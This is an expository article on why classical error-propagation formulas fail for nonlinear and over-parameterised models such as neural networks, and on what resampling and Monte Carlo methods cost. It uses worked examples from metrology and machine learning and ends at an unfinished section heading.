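# Uncertainty estimates for complex, nonlinear models: why classical formulas fail and what resampling costs

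## What an error bar on a trained model is supposed to cover

Uncertainty estimation is the branch of statistics that studies how far a number computed from data might be from the true value. The result is usually given as an error bar, such as a price of 310,000 euros plus or minus 15,000, or a test score of 76 plus or minus 3. A trained model is a function whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, have been set by a computer to fit a collection of examples. Neural networks are trained models with a few hundred to many billions of parameters, and their output is strongly nonlinear in those parameters. Classical error formulas assume a nearly linear model with few parameters and ample data. The main alternative, resampling, refits the model to many altered copies of the data and measures how much the results vary. It needs no formula but takes a great deal of computing.

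Whether either approach gives the right error bar depends on what the bar should cover, which is harder to settle for a trained model than for a thermometer. Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, attribute the difficulty to the model itself. Conventional evaluation of measurement uncertainty treats the equation linking the inputs to the result as known, often from physics, and calculates how uncertainty in the inputs affects the result. A machine-learning model is learned from data, so the equation is uncertain too.

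### Coverage

The standard vocabulary comes from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international rules for stating measurement uncertainty. Its *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) describes an estimate as an approximation of the true value of a property, and uncertainty as the doubt about that value that remains after measurement. The older and more detailed part of the guide, JCGM (2008), defines standard uncertainty as this doubt expressed as a standard deviation.

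A confidence interval turns the standard uncertainty into a range. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) formally defines 95% confidence intervals through the rule that computes their lower and upper limits from the data. Over repeated draws of the data, the limits must enclose the true value at least 95% of the time. This frequency, called the coverage, is a property of the rule, since a single interval either contains the true value or does not.

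Suppose that adult heights in a town have a standard deviation of 10 cm and that a surveyor measures 25 people at random to estimate the average. The standard uncertainty of the mean is 10/√25 = 2 cm, so the 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 × 2, or 3.9 cm. If the surveyor wrongly assumes a standard deviation of 5 cm, the interval shrinks to plus or minus 2 cm, and the true average will fall outside it in about one survey out of three (coverage 67%). If the surveyor assumes 20 cm, the interval widens to plus or minus 7.8 cm and coverage rises to 99.99%. The wider interval is safe, but a surveyor who needed a precision of 4 cm would measure 75 more people unnecessarily.

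One result is not enough to check an error bar because, as JCGM point out, an estimate with a large uncertainty may happen to lie very close to the true value. The usual test is a simulation in which the experimenter knows the truth and draws fresh data many times. In *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023) used a known formula as the truth, generated 100 training sets, built an interval for the same input each time and counted how many contained the right answer. They compared their own methods with alternatives including dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network and uses the scatter of the resulting predictions to measure uncertainty. With 16 input variables and 1,024 training examples, the 95% intervals from dropout contained the truth 87 times. Intervals from one of their own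 methods contained it 95 times and were about half as wide (0.039 against 0.076).

A wide interval can still miss the true value if it is centered in the wrong place. The dropout intervals had an average midpoint of 1.608, while the true value was 1.597. Coverage and width therefore have to be reported together. Measured coverage is also uncertain. With 100 repetitions, the standard uncertainty for a coverage of 95% is about 2 percentage points, so 87% is a real shortfall, but 95% and 97% are indistinguishable.

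### Noise in the outcome and doubt about the model

Two flats of the same size on the same street can sell for different prices. A model that receives only size and street as inputs x cannot predict both prices. Its best possible prediction, B(x), is the average price of all such flats. The difference between an actual price y and this ideal prediction, y − B(x), is outcome noise, also called aleatoric uncertainty. The difference between the trained model's prediction T(x) and the ideal one, T(x) − B(x), is the model's own error. Uncertainty about the size of that error is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty. More data and better training can shrink the model's error but not the outcome noise.

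The boundary is less firm than the two names suggest. Adding each flat's floor to the inputs turns part of the noise into structure the model can learn. Haußmann and colleagues give the example of a die roll, which is random only to someone who does not track the die's motion. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) describes an ongoing dispute in which some researchers question whether the division means anything, others find two categories too few, and one recent defence attributes the apparent failures to particular mathematical frameworks. To judge an error bar, it is enough that B(x) and the split both have definite values once the inputs and the measure of error are chosen.

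Huang and colleagues divide model uncertainty into three sources of error by placing two predictors between the trained model T and the ideal B. The first, A(x), is the average prediction over all the random starts and data orders that training could have used on the same data. The second, L(x), is the limit that A(x) would approach with unlimited data. The differences between T and A, A and L, and L and B each correspond to one source of error.

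The approximation error is L(x) − B(x). If prices level off for very large flats but the model is a straight line in floor area, even a million recorded sales will not remove this error. Huang and colleagues treat it as negligible for very wide networks, because such networks can approximate any continuous function. But a network that can represent a function may still not learn it, for instance when a penalty on large parameters stays in force as the data grow. This matters because their confidence intervals are designed to cover L(x), so they do not account for any approximation error.

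Data variability is the difference A(x) − L(x). It arises because last year's 500 sales could have been a different 500, which would have produced a different model. Most of classical statistics is about this term.

Training randomness is the difference T(x) − A(x). Suppose two analysts run the same program on the same 500 sales, each with different random starting values for the parameters. One might get a predicted price of 310,000 euros for a flat, and the other 318,000 for the same flat. Ordinary linear regression has no such term because, given enough data, it has a single best solution that a formula computes directly. A neural network has many nearly equivalent solutions, and training ends in one of them. Huang and colleagues call this procedural variability and note that it is present even with infinite data.

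The three differences add up to T(x) − B(x), because A and L cancel. The variances of the two random differences also add, so the total variance of the prediction is the variance of A across data sets plus the average variance of T within one data set. If data variability has a standard deviation of 4,000 euros and training randomness has one of 3,000, the total standard deviation is 5,000, the square root of 4,000² + 3,000². An analyst who only retrains on the same data measures only the 3,000 and reports a 95% interval of plus or minus 5,900 euros instead of 9,800. If the errors are normal and centred on zero, the reported interval contains L(x) about 76% of the time.

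Haußmann and colleagues draw nearly the same three-way division but warn that it is conceptual, since a larger data set can also make training more or less stable. They add domain shift, which occurs when a model is applied to data from a different source, such as when a model of Lisbon prices is used in Oslo. Most methods of estimating uncertainty are calibrated only for new data that resemble the training data, so their error bars may stay narrow in Oslo even when the predictions are badly off.

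### Four quantities that an error bar can describe

People speak of "the uncertainty of a model" when they may mean any of four things.

The most classical target is a parameter. In a linear model of flat prices, the coefficient on floor area is the price of an extra square metre, which someone may want to know for its own sake. Single parameters of a neural network rarely have such a meaning, because different parameter values can produce the same function. People then look instead at the model's prediction at one input, where the target is the average price of flats of this size on this street, B(x) or its stand-in L(x).

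A future outcome, such as the price this particular flat will fetch, also includes the outcome noise. In the survey of heights, the 95% interval for the average was plus or minus 3.9 cm. The 95% interval for the height of the next person through the door is plus or minus 20 cm, and surveying more people cannot bring it below 19.6 cm. The interval for the average would contain the next person's height only about 30% of the time. It is also a mistake to use an interval for outcomes as an interval for the average. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that produce intervals for future outcomes, guarantees coverage, but Haußmann and colleagues stress that the guarantee applies to outcomes and not parameters. An interval that contains 95% of sale prices does not show whether the average price is known to within 1,000 euros or 50,000.

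The fourth quantity is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. The error bar most often quoted for it covers the choice of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger population, so the standard error describes how much the score would vary with other questions of the same kind. In an example from Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. The random choice of questions alone gives each score a standard deviation of 5, so the difference is not evidence that the second model is better. Wang separates this noise from the noise that comes from a language model answering the same question differently each time. Averaging over repeated answers reduces only the second kind.

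Even when the model is fixed, its score can estimate two different quantities. *New Report*, released in February 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the larger set of similar questions. The simplest formula divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. It gives valid intervals for accuracy on the larger set, but unnecessarily wide ones for accuracy on the benchmark itself.

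None of this covers how the results would change if someone trained the model again. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) adapted language models to reason in Greek and trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random generator. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, while the error bar from sampling questions was plus or minus 3.4. Nearly all of that range comes from one bad run, in which the model failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time. These three runs are therefore too few to estimate the typical spread well, but they do show that the question-sampling error bar can leave out the larger part of the uncertainty. The effect was small in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), where three trainings of a model with 3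 billion parameters averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tasks. An estimate of training randomness from one project is therefore a poor guide to another.

The word "seed" can also mislead, because it doesn't always refer to a separate training run. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) reports standard deviations below 0.5 points over three seeds, but the seeds controlled only how one finished model produced its answers. Nobody retrained the model, and the questions stayed the same, so the paper warns against reading the spread as a confidence interval on the score. Some research checklists now aim to prevent such misreadings. Under the one in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026), authors should state which factors of variability their error bars capture, such as the data split or the random initialization.

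### Parametric and non-parametric models, and the cost of retraining

In a parametric model, the analyst fixes the form and the number of parameters in advance. A straight line fitted to sales data has two parameters, however many sales it summarises. A non-parametric model has no fixed list of parameters, and its complexity can grow with the data. For example, if a model prices a flat at the average of the ten most similar recorded sales, every new sale becomes part of the model. The classical method for parametric models is to estimate the uncertainty of each parameter and calculate how it affects the prediction. A non-parametric model may have no parameters to use in this way, so the analyst has to estimate the prediction's uncertainty directly.

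Neural networks are formally parametric, but a sufficiently wide network, under suitable training, behaves like kernel regression, a non-parametric method that predicts from a weighted combination of all the training labels. Huang and colleagues build their method on this result. The terms "parametric" and "non-parametric" also describe methods of error estimation. A parametric method assumes a shape for the noise, such as the normal curve, while a non-parametric one uses the data instead, as the usual bootstrap does when it refits the model to resampled examples.

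Most of the computation behind an error bar goes into refitting the model, so the natural way to measure it is to count training runs. Huang and colleagues say they can produce intervals from as few as four trained networks. The jackknife, which leaves out one observation at a time, needs as many runs as there are observations. The count is a rough measure, because training on a fifth of the data takes less computation than training on all of it, and adapting a finished language model takes a small fraction of the computation that went into building it. Still, the number of runs is what limits people in practice. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could not do enough runs to detect even their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power against the noise between seeds. They calculated that this would take about 11 runs for each configuration, and that an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

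## How classical error formulas work and how nonlinearity breaks them

Most classical error formulas start from a known function Y = f(X), an estimate x of its input, and the standard uncertainty u(x) of that estimate. They replace the function near x with its tangent, a step called linearisation, and calculate how much the output changes along the tangent when the input changes by u(x). Metrologists call this rule the law of propagation of uncertainty, and statisticians call it the delta method. It needs very little computing, but it fails when the function curves noticeably within the range of plausible inputs.

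### The first-order formula

A Taylor series writes the function as its value at x plus corrections that depend on its derivatives there:

f(X) = f(x) + f′(x)(X − x) + ½f″(x)(X − x)² + …

The first-order formula keeps the first two terms, so the output differs from f(x) by f′(x)(X − x). Squaring this difference and averaging over the possible values of X gives f′(x)²u²(x), because the average of (X − x)² is u²(x) by definition. The square root is the standard uncertainty of the output:

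u(y) = |f′(x)| u(x)

For example, suppose a square room has sides of 10 m with a standard uncertainty of 0.1 m. The area is 100 m², and its slope with respect to side length is 2 × 10 = 20 m, so the formula gives a standard uncertainty of 20 × 0.1 = 2 m². The exact value for normally distributed errors is 2.00005 m².

With several inputs, the output difference is a sum of terms cᵢ(Xᵢ − xᵢ), where cᵢ is the partial derivative of f with respect to input i. Squaring the sum produces squares and cross-products, and averaging gives

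u²(y) = Σ cᵢ²u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢcⱼu(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where the last sum runs over all pairs of inputs. The covariance u(xᵢ, xⱼ) measures how far the errors in two inputs move together. It equals their correlation times their two standard uncertainties.

When the uncertain inputs are the parameters of a fitted model, their covariances can matter a great deal. For example, a straight-line model might give the price of a flat as a + b × area, where a has a standard uncertainty of 20,000 euros and b has a standard uncertainty of 250 euros per square metre. Suppose their errors have a correlation of −0.98, since a line that starts too high usually rises too slowly. For a flat of 80 m², each parameter alone contributes 20,000 euros of uncertainty. The formula without the covariance gives a standard uncertainty of 28,300 euros for the price, while the full formula gives 4,000 euros.

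A model with p parameters has p(p + 1)/2 variances and covariances, which is 3 for the line and about 500 billion for a network with a million parameters. Classical statistics obtains them by inverting the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the parameters, individually and in pairs. The matrix has no inverse if the data leave some parameters undetermined.

For a linear function, the neglected terms are zero and the formula for u(y) is exact. The 95% interval needs a further assumption, usually that the output is normally distributed. The International Organization of Legal Metrology's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a reprint of a supplement to the JCGM guide, shows how this assumption can fail for a sum of four inputs. Three have a standard deviation of 1. The fourth has a standard deviation of 10 and is uniformly distributed between about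 −17.3 and 17.3. The formula gives the correct standard uncertainty, 10.1, but assuming a normal output gives a 95% interval of ±19.9, which is wider than the correct ±17.0.

### What the neglected terms do

The second-order term shifts the average output by ½f″(x)u²(x). If the input is normally distributed, it also adds ½f″(x)²u⁴(x) to the variance, and the third derivative contributes another term proportional to u⁴(x). Halving the input's uncertainty therefore divides the formula's variance by 4 and the leading omitted terms by 16, which is why the formula works well for precise measurements.

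A quick check is to see how much the slope changes when the input moves by one standard uncertainty. If the slope changes by 10%, the second-derivative term adds only 0.5% to the variance. If it changes by 100%, the term adds 50%. Where the slope is zero, the formula gives a variance of zero.

The function Y = X₁² + X₂² has zero slope when both estimates are 0. Suppose the inputs are independent and normal, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.005. The first-order formula gives an output of 0 with a standard uncertainty of 0. But squares cannot be negative, so any error in either input makes Y positive. The average of each square is 0.005² = 0.000025, so the average of Y is 0.00005. Each square has a variance of 2 × 0.005⁴, so the standard deviation of Y is 2 × 0.005², which is also 0.00005.

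OIML treats the same function as a problem in calibrating microwave power meters. A meter reflects part of the power that reaches it. Y is the fraction of power lost, and X₁ and X₂ are the two components of the meter's reflection coefficient. The example keeps the estimate of X₂ at 0 and moves the estimate of X₁ away from 0. The results below are in millionths, and the Monte Carlo intervals come from a million simulated draws of the inputs.

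| Estimate of X₁ | Standard uncertainty, first order | Standard uncertainty, exact | 95% interval, first order | 95% interval, Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 150 |
| 0.010 | 100 | 112 | −96 to 296 | 0 to 367 |
| 0.050 | 500 | 502 | 1,520 to 3,480 | 1,590 to 3,543 |

The failure at 0 is likely to come up in practice, because the engineer is aiming for a meter that reflects nothing. It is easy to notice, since an uncertainty of exactly zero is implausible. OIML warns more about estimates close to 0, where the formula gives an uncertainty that is small and plausible but wrong. Testing the software only on larger reflections would not reveal this error.

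Adding the second-order terms corrects the standard uncertainty at 0 but not the interval, which becomes −98 to 98 millionths. Half of that range is impossible, and the interval contains only 86% of the possible values of Y. The true distribution peaks at 0 and falls off on only one side, so no normal curve fits it. If the inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the exact standard uncertainty at 0 rises to 67 millionths, but the first-order value stays at 0. The JCGM guide has no second-order formula for correlated inputs.

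The first-order formula can miss uncertainty in products in the same way. In another of OIML's examples, a laboratory compares a 100 g weight with a reference weight and corrects for the buoyancy of the air. The correction is proportional to the product of the air's deviation from its standard density and a difference that depends on the densities of the two weights. The best estimate of each factor is 0, so the slope with respect to every density is 0, and the first-order formula leaves out the uncertainty in all three densities. It gives a standard uncertainty of 0.0539 mg. Simulation gives 0.0754 mg, 40% more, and the second-order formula gives 0.0750 mg.

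Training adjusts a model's parameters until the slope of the training error is close to zero, so a first-order estimate of the effect of parameter errors on that training error is also close to zero.

### The error depends on the scale

Many classifiers compute a score z and convert it into a probability with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the score is 4 with a standard uncertainty of 2. The probability at z = 4 is 0.982, and the slope there is p(1 − p) = 0.0177. The first-order formula gives a standard uncertainty of 0.035 and a 95% interval from 0.91 to 1.05, although no probability can exceed 1.

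The alternative is to calculate the interval for the score and convert its two ends to probabilities. The score's interval is 4 plus or minus 3.92, or 0.08 to 7.92, which converts to probabilities of 0.52 to 0.9996. Because the logistic function always increases, the true score lies inside its interval exactly when the true probability lies inside the converted one, so both intervals have the same coverage.

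Cutting the first-order interval off at 1 removes the impossible values but doesn't correct the lower end, where the error is larger. If the true score is normally distributed around 4 with a standard deviation of 2, the probability has a standard deviation of 0.126, more than three times the formula's value. The first-order interval then contains the true probability about 80% of the time. A user would conclude that the probability is at least 91%, when the data are also compatible with one only slightly above 50%.

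The two calculations use the same classifier and data and differ only in the scale on which the analyst draws the tangent. On the score scale, the function is a straight line and the formula is exact. On the odds scale, e^z, the formula performs even worse than on the probability scale. It gives 55 plus or minus 214, with a negative lower limit, whereas converting the interval from the score scale gives a range of 1.1 to about 2,750.

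Changing the scale solves the problem only if someone can find a suitable one. That is easy when a single quantity passes through an always-rising function. It is impossible for the power meter, because positive and negative reflections of equal size give the same loss.

### Curvature measures

Only part of the nonlinearity in a fitted model depends on how the analyst writes the parameters. Bates and Watts (1980), in *Relative Curvature Measures of Nonlinearity*, separated this part from the rest with a geometric argument. The model's predictions for the n observations form one point in n-dimensional space, and this point traces out a curve or surface as the parameters vary. Linearisation replaces the surface with a flat tangent plane and also assumes that equal steps in a parameter produce equal steps across that plane.

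Intrinsic curvature measures how far the surface bends away from the plane, and changing the parameterization does not affect it. Parameter-effects curvature measures how uneven the steps are, and a better choice of parameters can reduce it. For a one-parameter model, both curvatures come from the first derivative of the point's position (its velocity) and the second (its acceleration). The intrinsic curvature is the part of the acceleration at right angles to the curve, divided by the squared velocity, and the parameter-effects curvature is the part along the curve, divided by the same quantity.

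Multiplying either curvature by s√p, where s is the estimated noise and p the number of parameters, makes it independent of the units. Bates and Watts compared this scaled curvature with 1/√F, where F is the F-distribution value used to build the 95% confidence region. The linear approximation is good when the scaled curvature is well below this benchmark, which is about 0.5 for one parameter.

Suppose a chemist measures a concentration 16 times with a noise of 4 units and fits its logarithm as the parameter. All 16 predictions are equal, so they move along a straight line as the parameter changes, and the intrinsic curvature is 0. The parameter-effects curvature is the noise divided by the mean and by √16. It is 0.1 for a mean concentration of 10, but 0.5 for a mean of 2, which is too high. Fitting the concentration itself reduces the parameter-effects curvature to 0.

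Now suppose a boat is exactly 10 km from a lighthouse, and a navigator measures its east and north coordinates, each with a noise of 1 km, to find its bearing. The predicted positions lie on a circle, and equal steps in bearing are equal steps along it, so all the curvature is intrinsic. Its value is 1/10, and no choice of parameter will straighten the circle.

In most of the published data sets that Bates and Watts examined, the parameter-effects curvature was larger than the intrinsic curvature. This is encouraging for small models, because the analyst can reduce parameter-effects curvature by reparameterizing the model. The measures do not apply to large networks, because both the residual standard error s and the benchmark require more observations than parameters.

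### Kinks and hard decisions

Many neural networks contain a function called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Its slope is therefore 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. For an input with a standard uncertainty of 1, the first-order formula gives an output uncertainty of 0 if the input estimate is −0.1 and 1 if it is 0.1. If the input is normally distributed, the true standard deviations of the output are 0.55 and 0.62. A small change in the estimate thus moves the formula's result from far too small to far too large, while the true uncertainty barely changes. Second-order terms don't correct this, because the second derivative is 0 everywhere except at 0, where it does not exist.

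The classical formula does even worse when a model chooses the class with the highest score. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 0.5 points, with a standard uncertainty of 1 for the lead. Small changes in the scores don't change the output, so the slope is 0 and the formula gives an uncertainty of 0. But if the error is normal, there is a 31% chance that the true lead has the opposite sign. A benchmark score adds up many such decisions, so its slope with respect to the model's parameters is also 0 almost everywhere, however uncertain the parameters are.

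### Monte Carlo propagation

Simulation avoids derivatives altogether. The procedure in OIML has six steps:

1. Choose the number of trials, M.
2. Draw M sets of inputs at random from the probability distributions that describe them.
3. Run the model on each set.
4. Sort the M outputs.
5. Take their average as the estimate and their standard deviation as the standard uncertainty.
6. Read the interval from the sorted list.

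With a million trials, the symmetric 95% interval runs from the 25,000th smallest value to the 975,000th. For a lopsided distribution, the analyst may prefer the shortest interval that contains 95% of the values. For the power meter with both estimates at 0, the shortest interval is 0 to 150 millionths. The symmetric interval is about a fifth longer and excludes 0, the most likely value.

The analyst has to supply a full distribution for each input, whereas the first-order formula requires only a standard uncertainty. OIML recommends a normal distribution when only an estimate and its standard uncertainty are available, and a rectangular distribution when only upper and lower limits are known.

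The random error of the simulated average is inversely proportional to the square root of M, so one more correct digit takes a hundred times as many trials. A million trials often give a 95% interval whose length is correct to one or two significant digits. An analyst who does not want to choose M in advance can use an adaptive version, which runs batches of 10,000 trials for a 95% interval until the estimate, the standard uncertainty and both ends of the interval have settled to within a chosen tolerance.

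A million runs take seconds for a simple formula but more than 11 days for a model that needs one second per run. For such slow models, OIML suggests 50 or 100 runs. The analyst then calculates the average and standard deviation of the results and assumes a normal distribution. The standard uncertainty still accounts for nonlinearity, but the shape of the interval does not.

Simulation can also be used to check whether the classical formula was accurate enough. The analyst decides how many digits of the standard uncertainty matter and sets the tolerance at half a unit of the last digit. The formula passes if both ends of its interval agree with the simulated ones to within that tolerance. In the weighing example, the standard uncertainty to one digit is 0.08 mg, so the tolerance is 0.005 mg. The first-order interval fails because its ends are off by 0.045 and 0.043 mg, while the second-order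 interval passes with differences of 0.004 and 0.002 mg.

A pass applies only to the coverage probability tested, and in borderline cases the result can change from one simulation to the next. For a sum of four rectangular inputs of equal width, the formula passed against one simulation and failed against a repeat with different random numbers. Both simulations were already run to a fifth of the tolerance, as OIML recommends, which takes about 25 times as many trials as running to the tolerance itself.

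Monte Carlo propagation needs only a continuous function, whereas the first-order formula also needs continuous derivatives near the estimates, so simulation still works when the function has kinks. A classifier that outputs a single label, such as "cat" or "dog", does not meet even the weaker condition. An analyst can still count how often each label occurs across the simulations, but an interval between labels has no meaning.

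Monte Carlo propagation varies the inputs but keeps the model's trained parameters fixed. If a trained network prices flats, a million runs with slightly different floor areas show how errors in measuring the area affect the price. The spread of these prices includes neither data variability nor training randomness, which contributed 4,000 and 3,000 euros in the earlier example. If errors in the area independently contribute another 4,000, the total standard uncertainty is 6,400 euros. A 95% interval from Monte Carlo propagation alone would be plus or minus 7,800 euros, and with normal errors its actual coverage would be about 78%. To include the missing sources of uncertainty, the analyst could also draw the parameters at random, but would first need a distribution for them, for instance from refitting the model on resampled data.

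### How metrologists treat learned models

Metrologists now use neural networks in place of physical equations in measurements. Adel and colleagues, at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, argue that the uncertainty about such a model is often larger than for one based on physics. One way to limit this uncertainty is to keep the model small. To recalibrate thermometers in high-temperature equipment, the laboratory trained a model to find when a piece of metal inside the sensor melts. The model has only a few parameters, each describing a feature of the melting curve.

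A later analysis from the same laboratory gives a fuller list of what can go wrong. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, name five sources of uncertainty in a classifier's prediction:

- errors in the training data, including wrong labels
- inputs that do not contain enough information to determine the class
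- the choice of model type
- the fitted parameters
- measurement errors in the new input

Monte Carlo propagation through a fixed classifier accounts only for measurement errors in the new input. The methods in the JCGM guides can also include a model's parameters as uncertain inputs, so in principle they apply to any learned model that predicts a number. They do not apply to class labels, because a label has no standard deviation. Bilson and colleagues therefore propose reporting a probability for each class and deriving summary measures of uncertainty from them.

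The number of sources of uncertainty that such probabilities cover depends on the model. In their study of land cover in satellite images, Bilson and colleagues used a fairly simple statistical classifier and could model four of the five sources explicitly. To detect an irregular heartbeat, they used a neural network with dropout, which reflects uncertainty from the data and the model but does not model the individual sources.

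The obstacle for models that predict a number is that the JCGM guide treats the model's uncertainty as negligible beside that of the measured inputs. *Machine Learning-Based Measurement Models* (Angrisani, Arpaia et al., 2025) proposes testing this assumption by calibrating a network against known reference values, as if it were an instrument. Unlike Monte Carlo propagation, this procedure can reveal errors in what the network has learned.

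They tried it on an electrical circuit in which an exact formula gives an unknown resistance from five other quantities. They trained a network on 5,000 simulated examples, covering 50 resistances between 100 and 5,000 ohms, and had it make 30 predictions for each resistance. For many resistances, the model's standard uncertainty came close to their 1% limit. When they measured a real resistor of 1,100 ohms and propagated the input errors through the network and through the formula, the two results were incompatible. They then trained a new network on 490,000 examples. The typical error fell from 84 to 17 ohms, the new network's result agreed with the formula, and its model uncertainty was smaller than the uncertainty from the inputs.

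The example shows that simulating input errors can produce a well-behaved spread of results around a wrong answer. The remedy is harder to copy, because the researchers could generate 98 times as much data only by using the formula that the network was meant to replace. Their calibration may also be too favourable, because they use the scatter of the mean of 30 predictions as the uncertainty. If the errors are independent, single predictions scatter about 5.5 times as much.

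The same group has since dropped the requirement that model uncertainty be negligible. In *Addressing Nonnegligible Model Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Assisted Measurements*, Angrisani, Cacciapuoti and colleagues (2026) warn that applying the JCGM guides directly to a learned model may understate the uncertainty, because more or better data cannot always make the model's contribution negligible. They propose a nested simulation in which the analyst draws M sets of inputs and runs the network on each, as before, then adds Q random draws of the model's own error separately to each output. The standard deviation of the resulting M × Q values includes both input and model uncertainty.

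If only the standard uncertainty matters, it is simpler to add the two variances. Either way, the analyst needs to know how the model's errors are distributed. For a network that always gives the same output for the same input, Angrisani and colleagues take this distribution from calibration, which requires independently measured reference values. For models whose output varies, they suggest dropout or deep ensembles (groups of networks trained from different random starts).

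## What happens when a model has too many parameters for its data to determine

Classical statistics gives a probability distribution for a model's fitted parameters. If θ is the list of true parameters and θ̂ is the list that best fits n observations, then for large n, θ̂ is approximately normal with mean θ and covariance I⁻¹/n, where I is the Fisher information matrix for one observation. For a model with normal noise of standard deviation σ, each entry of I is the product of the prediction's slopes with respect to two parameters, averaged over the inputs and divided by σ².

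The theorem requires that the model can represent the truth and that only one parameter value does so. It also requires that the Fisher matrix is invertible and that there are many observations per parameter. Large neural networks usually violate all of these conditions except perhaps the first. Smaller models can violate them one at a time, which makes the consequences of each violation easier to see.

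### Two parameters that matter only as a product

In the model y = a·b·x plus noise, the data determine only the product a·b. If 100 observations give a best-fitting slope of 6, then a = 2 and b = 3 fit exactly as well as a = 200 and b = 0.03.

The prediction abx has slope bx with respect to a and ax with respect to b. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and x² averages 1, the Fisher matrix per observation has b² and a² on its diagonal and ab off the diagonal. Its determinant is a²b² − (ab)² = 0, so the matrix has no inverse. The classical standard errors of a and b are computed from that inverse, so they are undefined.

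The prediction still has a correct interval. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse inverts a matrix only in the directions where it is nonzero and enters 0 for the rest. In this example it equals the Fisher matrix divided by (a² + b²)². At a = 2 and b = 3, the first-order formula for the prediction at x = 1 gives a variance of

(3² × 9 + 2 × 3 × 2 × 6 + 2² × 4) / (169 × 100) = 0.01

and therefore a standard uncertainty of 0.1. Fitting the slope directly as a single parameter gives the same value, and so does any other nonzero choice of a and b with the same product. The pseudo-inverse also gives a standard uncertainty of 0.023 for a alone, which is absurd for a number that could just as well be 200. It assigns no uncertainty to the undetermined direction. This does not harm the prediction, which stays constant along that direction.

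The usual reply to complaints about unidentified parameters is that people who use neural networks need predictions, which the data can determine well. In *On the validity of using the delta method for calculating the uncertainty*, Malmström, Skog and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this claim for linearised models. If the extra parameters add no flexibility, the pseudo-inverse gives the same prediction uncertainty as the smallest adequate model. If they do add flexibility, as when an analyst fits a cubic to data from a quadratic, the calculated uncertainty is larger. The researchers concluded that the delta method does not understate the uncertainty of an over-parameterised model, and confirmed the pattern in simulations of tyre friction with 200 measurements and small networks.

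The proof for flexible models assumes far more observations than parameters. One reason is that the formula estimates the noise from the average squared training error. A linear model with p = 100 parameters and n = 200 observations fits half the noise variance, so this estimate makes the interval 29% too narrow and lowers its coverage to about 83%. A network that fits its training data perfectly has a training error of 0, so the formula gives every prediction an uncertainty of 0. Dividing the summed squared error by n − p instead of n corrects the linear case, but only when p is smaller than n.

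The formula also fails for the product model at a = b = 0, where the prediction's derivatives with respect to a and b are both 0 and the formula gives an uncertainty of 0. Ordinary least squares almost never produces this estimate, but adding weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the parameters, can. For a given product ab, the smallest possible value of a² + b² is 2|ab|, so weight decay in effect penalizes the absolute value of the slope ab. In the example with 100 observations, adding 10(a² + b²) to half the sum of squared errors changes every least-squares slope estimate between −0.2 and 0.2 to exactly 0.

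The first-order standard error can also be too large when the data determine each parameter separately. *Wald tests of singular hypotheses* (Drton and Xiao, 2013) considers the hypothesis that the product of two such parameters is 0. The usual test divides the estimated product by its first-order standard error. If both parameters are 0, this ratio has half the spread of a standard normal variable. A test that should reject a true hypothesis one time in 20 then does so less than once in 10,000, and the matching interval is far too wide.

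### A redundant hidden unit

In a neural network, non-identifiability can reach the predictions themselves. Consider a network with two hidden units,

v₁ tanh(w₁x + c₁) + v₂ tanh(w₂x + c₂)

and suppose that the true function is 2 tanh(x), which needs only one. The network can reproduce it by setting v₂ = 0, and then w₂ and c₂ can take any values. It can also give both units the same shape and split the weight of 2 between them. These two sets of exact solutions cross, so the true parameters form a branching surface instead of a single point.

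At v₂ = 0 the prediction does not change with w₂ or c₂, so they add nothing to a variance computed with the pseudo-inverse. But once v₂ differs from 0, they control where the second unit bends the curve. Training tries many positions for the bend and keeps one that matches the noise well. For a position fixed in advance, the improvement in fit (twice the gain in log-likelihood) would exceed 3.84 in 5% of data sets. With 20 independent positions to choose from, the largest improvement would exceed 3.84 in 64%.

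The number of effectively independent positions grows with the data, because steep hidden units can isolate smaller groups of points. Fukumizu (2003), in *Likelihood ratio of unidentifiable models and multilayer neural networks*, proved that the improvement in fit eventually exceeds any fixed bound if the network has a redundant unit and its parameters are unrestricted. With two or more redundant units, the improvement grows at least as fast as log n, where n is the number of data points. In a regular model, its distribution approaches a fixed chi-square distribution as n grows.

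Limiting the size of the parameters stops the growth but does not restore the classical result. In *Asymptotics for regression models under loss of identifiability*, Rynkiewicz (2013) showed that the reduction in squared error then approaches the noise variance times the largest squared value among a set of correlated normal variables (a Gaussian process), one for each direction in which the function can change. Practical networks are closer to this case because their weights stay finite.

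The improvement in fit depends only on the fitted function, so the extra variability is in the function itself. No choice of parameters or pseudo-inverse removes it, so the argument about predictions fails here.

### What replaces the normal limit

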